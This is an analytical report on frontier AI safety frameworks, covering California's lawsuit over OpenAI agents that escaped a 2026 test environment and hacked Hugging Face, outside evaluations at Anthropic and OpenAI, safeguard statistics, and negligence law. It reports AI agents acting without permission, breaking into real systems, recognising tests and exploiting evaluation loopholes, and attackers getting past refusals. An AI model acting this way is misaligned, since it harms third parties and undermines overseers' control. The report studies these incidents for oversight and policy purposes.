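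California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately trains and tests models without some of the protections its public models have, while assuring the public that it watches these tests closely.

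Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state still has to prove its allegations, and a breach of internal policies is not necessarily a breach of the published framework. The framework's safeguards during development apply only at the Critical level, and it is unclear whether the models OpenAI was testing in July, before its announcement about Astra, had already reached that level. Safeguards that apply only once a model reaches a threshold can come too late if testing for that threshold is itself dangerous.

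Pusateri has a point about other companies. Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. If such incidents are widespread, the companies may well be alike in failing to keep their models under control.

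The investigation also provided a rare check on voluntary disclosure, which can leave out failures as well as good security. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may be based on slightly different definitions. If they aren't, anyone relying on OpenAI's publications would have known of at most about a third of the incidents.

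### California's law and its first year

Under California's S.B. 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. By early December 2026, the state appeared to have taken no public enforcement action under S.B. 53. It brought its case against OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

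On penalties alone, this choice is odd. The unfair-competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of S.B. 53. But courts may count violations differently, and the state is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender profits and change its practices. The state may also have chosen this law because S.B. 53 holds a company to what it wrote, and a framework that leaves most decisions to the company is hard to violate.

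The absence of a case under S.B. 53 is therefore weak evidence that companies have complied. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what they say. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Starting in January 2027, the state must publish annual summaries of safety incidents and employees' reports, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that these will be anonymised and aggregated. They may show how often things go wrong across the industry, but not which company broke its framework.

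### What outsiders could not see

Until recently, companies often gave outside testers only the finished model, shortly before its release. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A model can do serious harm while staff are using it inside the company, long before its release.
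- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to an alert. Testers can't see these by questioning the model.
- A model may behave better if it recognises that someone is testing it.

Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside the companies, but the July attack supports the conclusion.

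Outsiders can only partly check whether a developer follows its framework. They can test a released model's filters, but they can't watch the company decide that a threshold does not apply, or see whether it stored the model's weights as it promised.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies gave some outside evaluators access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal, as these three arrangements show.

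| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Subject | The risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
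| Publication | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can remove non-public information | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits on its work | Transluce publishes its findings |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two OpenAI pilots. OpenAI can also remove confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

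On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced it to act, but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. OpenAI may therefore have kept the promise it negotiated with its competitors but not the stronger one Altman made alone.

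METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's framework depends on whether progress has doubled in speed. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

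Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where evidence would help them most. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes. But METR came up with the idea behind Anthropic's framework, so it is a better judge of whether Anthropic follows the framework than of whether the framework is good.

None of these three assignments is a full audit of a framework. Apollo and Transluce are studying whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. Their work may reveal a lot about OpenAI's monitoring, but probably little about how well it protects its model weights or whether it would stop when its framework required it to.

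### The record for each element

| Element | Documented | Contradicted or disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google strengthened safeguards when they could not rule out serious biological risk | Anthropic set aside a literal reading of its own threshold; reviewers found no link between xAI's thresholds and its decisions | Whether most other companies have ever acted on a threshold |
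| Model-weight security | Five of 16 companies had disclosed at least one of three measures by the end of 2024 | OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its own research systems, though this is not the same as stealing weights | Whether companies meet the security levels in their frameworks |
| Deployment mitigations | OpenAI published test results for Astra's safeguards at release | California alleges that OpenAI removed protections during testing and did not monitor the models adequately | How consistently companies protect models that only their staff use |
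| Halting conditions | OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra | Four leading companies weakened earlier pledges to pause | Whether any company has continued when its framework required it to stop |
| Elicitation | Reviewers credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in some tests | Reviewers found large gaps in xAI's testing, including no results on automated research | Whether testers try as hard as a determined attacker would |
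| Governance review | Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in | OpenAI's pilot fell short of its chief executive's pledge | What internal reviewers advised, and how often leaders overruled them |

Most of the documented conduct comes from two or three companies, so it can't show that developers generally follow any of these elements. The evidence is especially thin for weight security, the element with the strongest case for being sound practice. Many companies probably protect their weights better than their disclosures suggest, but OpenAI's agents reached systems that the company had strong reason to protect.

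## Whether the shared safeguards have been shown to work

A developer can follow its framework fully and still cause a disaster if the safeguards don't work. Trials, deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and less than catastrophic failures can show whether they work, and some of each occurred in 2025 and 2026.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of 15 July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models acting against its intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged how much of the company's apparent safety came from its safeguards and how much from the limits of its models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".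 Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably detect a higher risk if there were one.

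That doubt makes Anthropic's conclusion much weaker evidence. Suppose a company's method leads it to report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when the risk is high. A report of low risk then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Someone who started at even odds should end up only about 58% confident that the risk is low.

Anthropic's own argument also depends heavily on the characteristics of its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic is less confident about its safeguards, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent catastrophic harm from a model with such misalignment. After seeing examples withheld from the public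 version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than that version suggested, and recommended testing the whole monitoring system by attacking it.

An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and for automated research it may soon no longer hold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access to private data, also found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

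### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is useful only if test results predict what a model could do in the world. The threshold should separate models that could give an attacker real help from those that could not.

For biological weapons, the most direct test is a trial that compares novices using a model with novices using only the internet. Anthropic found the results of one such trial ambiguous, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had strong biological safeguards partly because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei may have had different trials in mind, or statistically ambiguous results may still concern someone deciding whether to take precautions.

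Such trials easily produce ambiguous results because few novices succeed. If the model doubled the success rate, from 5% with the internet to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each group, researchers could expect two or three successes with the internet and five with the model, a difference that could easily be luck. Researchers also can't ask anyone to make a real weapon, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks. Even after a clear result, they would have to guess how far success would carry over to a project that also requires materials, secrecy and a way to release the pathogen.

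Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common biological threshold from expected harm, as they had done for cyberattacks, but concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Experts can still check a company's reasoning. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from novel ones, as 春夏冬 reports. The review was a well-informed second opinion on Anthropic's evidence and included no new experiments.

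Cyber tests are closer to real attacks. Anterola and colleagues consider the simulated corporate network with its 32-step attack the best public proxy for the abilities that cyber thresholds describe, though "not a direct estimate of operational cybercrime success". They also show why small improvements can matter. In their model, an attack succeeds only if every phase does, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five phases succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If an AI model raises each phase's success rate to 90%, the attack's rate rises to 59%. A developer who tested the phases separately might see only modest gains.

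Such predictions are much harder to check against actual harm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the world's cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model added $20 billion a year, which would be severe by any company's definition, the increase would be too small to detect in those figures. In the summer of 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real organisations, which is cruder evidence that cyber tests measure a real ability.

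Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the rate of progress with automation as a major cause, a clear number that nobody can measure precisely. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of this assessment was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

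METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question with access to Anthropic's internal data:

| Measure of Anthropic's speed-up | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times | – |
| Progress on a combined index of benchmarks since October 2025 | About 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 in the main analysis; 1.1–2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty |
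| Judgement of most of METR's team for October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Staff's own view of their personal productivity, from informal polls | About 12 times | METR treated this as very loose evidence |

The range extends well below and well above the threshold, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, but that figure was subjective. Judging whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold will probably get harder, because its best tests in this area have saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one once both get nearly everything right.

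Low scores on capability tests are less trustworthy than high ones, because a model can fail a test of an ability it has. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both found that some newer models behaved better than an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5. They disagreed about whether the models had been trained better or had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That disagreement is a reason for others to be cautious about relying on good results in these tests.

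### Model-weight security

Companies whose frameworks include weight security promise to keep particular kinds of attacker from copying a model. Google's security level for its cyber threshold, for example, covers insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. To test such a promise, a company could hire a team with similar skills, money and time, give some of its members an ordinary employee's access, and see whether they reach the weights. Even a failed attempt would be informative if the company published how hard the team had tried.

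The main outside reviews of 2026 had other purposes, so they can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI would withstand the attackers named in its own framework. A company's security team may have tested this privately and would have good reason not to publish the details, but it could still publish the size of the effort and whether it succeeded.

Some indirect evidence emerged in summer 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that its models had exploited weaknesses in its internal research infrastructure. An AI agent working inside a company is in some ways like a dishonest employee, and these agents got past boundaries that should have contained them. However, a company would normally protect its weights more heavily than a research machine.

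Perfect weight security would also have a limited effect. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Researchers have used fewer than 100 training examples to remove some of the protections built into such models. If a developer secures the weights of a model that has crossed a biological threshold, and a downloadable model reaches the same level nine months later, the security has kept the ability from attackers for nine months at most. That delay could be very valuable if governments and hospitals use it to prepare, but a framework can't ensure that they will.

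### Deployment mitigations

Safeguards on deployed models have faced more attacks and produced more quantitative data than any other shared element. Showing that they work means showing that a determined person can't get enough dangerous help from the model to make a difference.

Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slightly over that period. One public exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

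The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt has the same chance of success and doesn't depend on the others, a 50% chance over ten attempts implies about 7% per attempt, and 50 attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber tests:

| Share of attempts refused | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
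|---|---|---|
| 59% (Astra's predecessor) | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 91.5% (Astra) | 59% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Account monitoring may catch a persistent attacker after a few failures, which would lower the attacker's real chance of success. But an attacker who finds something that works can use it again, which would raise it. One answer also counts as a success in the table, although a serious project might need dozens. Still, a refusal rate that sounds high can leave a patient attacker with a good chance if refusals are the only protection.

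Developers therefore use several layers. If a filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers that Astra fails to refuse, less than 1% of attempts get through both. But the filter adds nothing if whatever defeats the refusals also defeats the filter. A developer can't find out whether this happens by testing each layer alone, so the most useful figure would be the share of attempts that get through all the layers together. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use still had important gaps.

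Good test results also don't help if a safeguard isn't running where it should be. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. According to rud.is, the gap led Anthropic to raise its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". SecureBio had accepted the earlier estimate in a review published the month before the disclosure. Even careful reviewers can't correct for a fault the company hasn't found if they work from the company's documents.

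Some evidence comes from real misuse. In the same October statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This suggests that some people try and that the safeguards stop some of them. It can't show what share of attempts they stop, because the company counts only the ones it notices.

The amount of harm the safeguards prevent is even harder to determine. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from a restricted model by multiplying the harm it would do with public access by a fraction. If a model would add $10 billion of cyber damage a year with public access, restricting access would leave $1 billion if the fraction is one tenth, or $5 billion if it is one half. A decision about release could depend on this fraction, but Anterola and colleagues identify it as the part of their calculation with the weakest evidence,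 and they chose their own values for illustration.

### Governance review and halting

A review process works if it finds problems and somebody acts on them. A delayed release is evidence of this if the review caused the delay.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented case. Eleven days after announcing the pause in some of its work on the model, the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also delayed a model release that week, citing a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026). Astra itself came out less than four weeks after the pause began. Mowshowitz had noted in *AI #181* that the model was still on track for wide release even though OpenAI had classified it as Critical.

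The process seems to have changed how OpenAI developed Astra, and perhaps its release date. It is unclear how much of this was due to the framework, because OpenAI had just had a very public security failure, and most companies would slow down after that whatever their policies required. The pause was also partial and short, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build.

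Amodei lists the delay of Anthropic's Mythos among decisions that were good for safety and commercially costly. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic delayed Mythos because of a reviewer, a threshold or some other consideration.

Outside review has a clearer record of improving what companies know and publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low", and expected the company to revise the public report. By August, Anthropic rated that risk as low. Anthropic also discovered an incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It had earlier searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had attacked real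 systems, and found three. Its staff then noticed a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

### What the shared elements failed to prevent in summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious public test of a framework so far, though an unplanned one. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents working independently on a very difficult cyber challenge. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them began communicating with one another without permission. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI did not know that its agents were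 hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's framework had all the main shared elements at the time:

| Element | Its state during the July tests | Why it did not prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | OpenAI had two cyber thresholds | Agents did the damage during the testing that a developer needs to place a model |
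| Elicitation | OpenAI was trying to measure the models' underlying abilities | To do so, it reduced the models' refusals |
| Deployment mitigations | OpenAI had deliberately weakened them | They mainly protect against outside users |
| Model-weight security | OpenAI's framework included it | Its purpose is to stop theft, and the agents were already inside |
| Halting conditions | OpenAI's framework included them | Staff can't halt something they don't know about |
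| Governance review | OpenAI had internal oversight | OpenAI considered the tests routine |

Two of the shared elements conflicted in this incident, because a developer has to switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". This is good practice for elicitation, but safety during testing then depends almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment and on staff noticing when it fails, neither of which is among METR's nine elements.

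The same weakness appeared at other organisations that year:

| Tests | Connection to the internet | Usual cyber safeguards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents got past the controls meant to prevent it | Reduced | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| AISI, reported August 2026 | AISI allowed it, as was then its standard practice | Off | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
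| Anthropic, disclosed July to September 2026 | An outside partner's tests allowed it by mistake | Off | Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents |

In the AISI tests, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic's four incidents can't give a comparable rate, because most of the 481 million transcripts it searched came from tests in which the model could not reach a real system.

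These cases show that frameworks written mainly around release can fail to cover a dangerous period before release. They don't show that the safeguards on released models fail, since those safeguards were off or reduced. The companies had some warning of this gap, because in February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

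Near misses at least give developers feedback that thresholds rarely provide. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, alerts and incident response, and AISI stopped allowing internet access by default. Outsiders know more about what the agents did than about whether these fixes are good enough. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

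### How well tested each element is

In the ratings below, "tested" means that outsiders have tried to make a safeguard fail under realistic conditions and that their published results are good enough to judge the claim made for it. "Partly tested" means that direct evidence supports judging only some of the claim. The ratings use only public evidence from trials, reviews and incidents, so a company's private tests might justify a higher rating.

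| Element | Rating | Best evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Partly tested | Models that did well in cyber tests also broke into real systems; trials with novices have given ambiguous results in biology | Whether the thresholds are at the right level, and whether a model below one is safe |
| Elicitation | Partly tested | Tests with reduced refusals have revealed serious cyber abilities | Whether a low score reflects low ability when models can recognise tests |
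| Model-weight security | Untested | OpenAI's agents got past some internal boundaries, which is only indirect evidence | Whether the attackers named in frameworks could copy the weights |
| Deployment mitigations | Partly tested | Attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time; Astra refused 91.5% of attempts | How well all the layers work together, and how much harm they prevent |
| Halting conditions | Untested | OpenAI paused some work on Astra for less than four weeks | Whether a company would stop completely, for as long as the safeguards took |
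| Governance review | Partly tested | METR's reviews led to corrections at Anthropic and helped to reveal a missed incident | Whether reviewers can block a release that a company's leaders want |

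## How courts weigh industry custom

Outsiders have not fully tested any of the shared elements, but a court can't postpone its decision until they do. If an AI model harms someone and the victim sues, a jury has to decide whether the developer was careful enough, based on the available evidence. That evidence may include custom, which in law means what firms in a trade usually do.

The most common claim for accidental harm is negligence. The plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused them a real loss. Reasonable care is the care an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances, and it does not require preventing every accident.

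In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a developer could isolate its test network for $200,000 a year, and this would remove a 2% yearly chance that its AI agents escape and do $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a reasonable developer would isolate the network. Jurors seldom get such neat figures, and nobody has reliable ones for frontier AI. The practice of other firms at least gives them something to compare the defendant with.

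### A brakeman, two tugs and a shower door

In February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a railway brakeman named Behymer climbed onto icy freight cars to release the brakes. The engine picked up the cars and then stopped suddenly. The jolt threw him off balance, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars. The railway argued that its liability should depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way.

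The Supreme Court disagreed. Holmes (1903) wrote in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Some jolting is normal on a freight train, but this crew knew that a man was standing on ice, so a jury could find that they had a duty to stop gently.

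The best-known case on custom concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York in March 1928. They passed a safe anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because their masters had received a radio forecast. The two tugs had radios too, but these belonged to the masters and did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

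In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though carrying them was not industry custom. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could warn the master of a slow, vulnerable tow about dangers he had no other way to discover. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore make the final decision about what care is required, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court was deciding whether the tugs were seaworthy, but judges have applied its reasoning to negligence ever since.

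Hand did not have to overrule a custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not. When some firms have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". Some later judges have therefore read the case narrowly. In a 1972 securities case, a federal court in Ohio took Hand to mean that courts override custom only when later technology has made it negligent.

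In *Trimarco v. Klein*, the plaintiff used custom to show that a landlord had been careless. Vincent Trimarco was getting out of his bath in July 1976 when the tub's door, made of ordinary glass, shattered and cut him badly. His experts testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlord's own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used plastic or safety glass when they installed a new enclosure. The jury assessed the damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40% for Trimarco's own carelessness.

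New York's highest court agreed that this evidence could support a verdict for Trimarco. Fuchsberg (1982) explained in *Trimarco v. Klein* that a custom need not be universal, as long as it is fairly well defined and belongs to the same business. Following a custom may help show due care, and ignoring it may help show negligence if doing so caused the accident. Neither is conclusive, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". The court still ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a safety-glass law that applied only to doors installed after July 1973, and Trimarco's door was older.

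### Why doctors were different

American courts traditionally gave doctors more deference. In a malpractice case, custom was normally the standard itself, so a doctor who had done what competent colleagues usually do was not negligent. Jurors can't judge how a surgeon should treat an aneurysm as easily as they can judge a jolting train. Courts also trusted medical customs to be sound because doctors shared the same training and had a professional duty to their patients.

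The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had it. The Supreme Court of Washington nevertheless held two doctors negligent for not giving a young patient this simple, harmless test. If the test had cost $5, finding one case would have cost about $125,000. Jurors may be as qualified as doctors to decide whether that is too much to save someone's sight. Many states have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, while still relying heavily on medical experts.

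AI developers might ask for the same deference, since their work is at least as hard for a jury to understand. But they have no licence, no common training and no professional duty to the people their models might harm. Doctors also get far more feedback on their work than developers do, yet many established medical practices failed when researchers tested them.

### Should courts defer to custom?

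The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) that courts should give custom more weight than Hand did. His argument is strongest where the firm and the victim had a contract. If a radio saves the owners of barges and cargo more than it costs, they will pay a little extra for a tug that has one, and towing companies will compete to supply it. A practice that survives this bargaining probably balances cost and safety better than a judge can after an accident. The tugs' owner and the barge owner had a contract, so on this view *The T. J. Hooper* was a poor case for playing down custom. According to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*, the trial judge had relied on custom, requiring radios because tugs already used them widely.

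The argument fails for strangers, who have no chance to bargain. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests in July 2026, and Xinhua reports that the agents reached five of its customers' datasets. With AI, bargaining may even make custom less safe. A developer and its customers might both prefer a model that refuses less, even though a criminal could use it to attack people who had no say in that choice.

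Firms may also underprotect strangers because they could never pay for the worst harms. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million because it can lose no more than its assets. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would therefore be worth ten times its cost to society but only a tenth of its cost to the developer. If every competitor makes the same calculation, custom will not include the safeguard.

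Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) object to custom for a different reason. In *Torts and Innovation*, they argue that courts still rely on it heavily, and that this "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators". Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains their argument with a medical example. A doctor who innovates necessarily departs from custom, so the innovation can look unreasonable if it causes harm.

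The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the usual filter allows ten harmful incidents a year, each causing $1 million of damage, and a new kind allows only two. A company with the usual filter can point to custom and loses 10% of the resulting lawsuits, so it expects to pay $1 million. A company with the new filter has to defend an unfamiliar choice and loses 60%, so it expects to pay $1.2 million despite causing a fifth of the harm. These figures are invented, and the problem mostly disappears if the company adds the new filter to the usual one instead of replacing it. Hand's rule also encourages companies to adopt new safeguards, since one company's safeguard can make its competitors look careless.

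The legal scholar Solomon proposes a middle course, in which courts would presume that signs of social norms, such as statutes, custom and the market, show what care requires. This would make verdicts easier to predict than leaving everything to a jury. For AI, much would depend on what a court counted as the custom. If having a capability threshold were enough, no matter where the company had set it, a developer could gain the presumption with very little effort.

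### Using the shared elements against a developer

Suppose a developer releases a coding model without first testing its full abilities, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sued for negligence, it could point out that about half of the frameworks METR compared include an intention to do such testing. The frameworks would also help it show that the harm was foreseeable, since most name cyberattack as a threat.

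The developer could point out that a framework mostly records what a company intends to do, whereas the landlord's agent in *Trimarco* testified about what landlords actually did. There is little public evidence of what AI companies actually do, so the hospital would probably need internal records or testimony from competitors' staff. A company like Cohere or Nvidia could also argue that it is not in the same business as OpenAI.

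Causation could be even harder to prove. If the criminals could have used a competitor's model just as easily, the developer will argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Marginal-risk clauses rest on the same reasoning, which may work better in court than as a safety policy. US courts are also often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, though less so if the company could have foreseen it.

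The strength of a claim would vary from element to element:

| Element | What a plaintiff could argue | What a developer could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model-weight security | Eleven of twelve frameworks include it, and the methods are well known | Companies don't agree on how much is enough |
| Deployment mitigations | All twelve frameworks include them, so a developer with none ignored a clear custom | It had the usual filters, and no filter stops everything |
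| Capability thresholds | Without one, the developer had no set point at which to add safeguards | Companies put their thresholds in different places, so there is no common level |
| Halting conditions | Several competitors promised to stop until their safeguards were ready | Companies have hardly ever stopped, so stopping is not a custom |
| Elicitation | The developer never found out what its model could do | Nobody outside knows how hard other companies try |
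| Governance review | Six leading companies have agreed to hire outside auditors | An auditor would not have prevented this accident |

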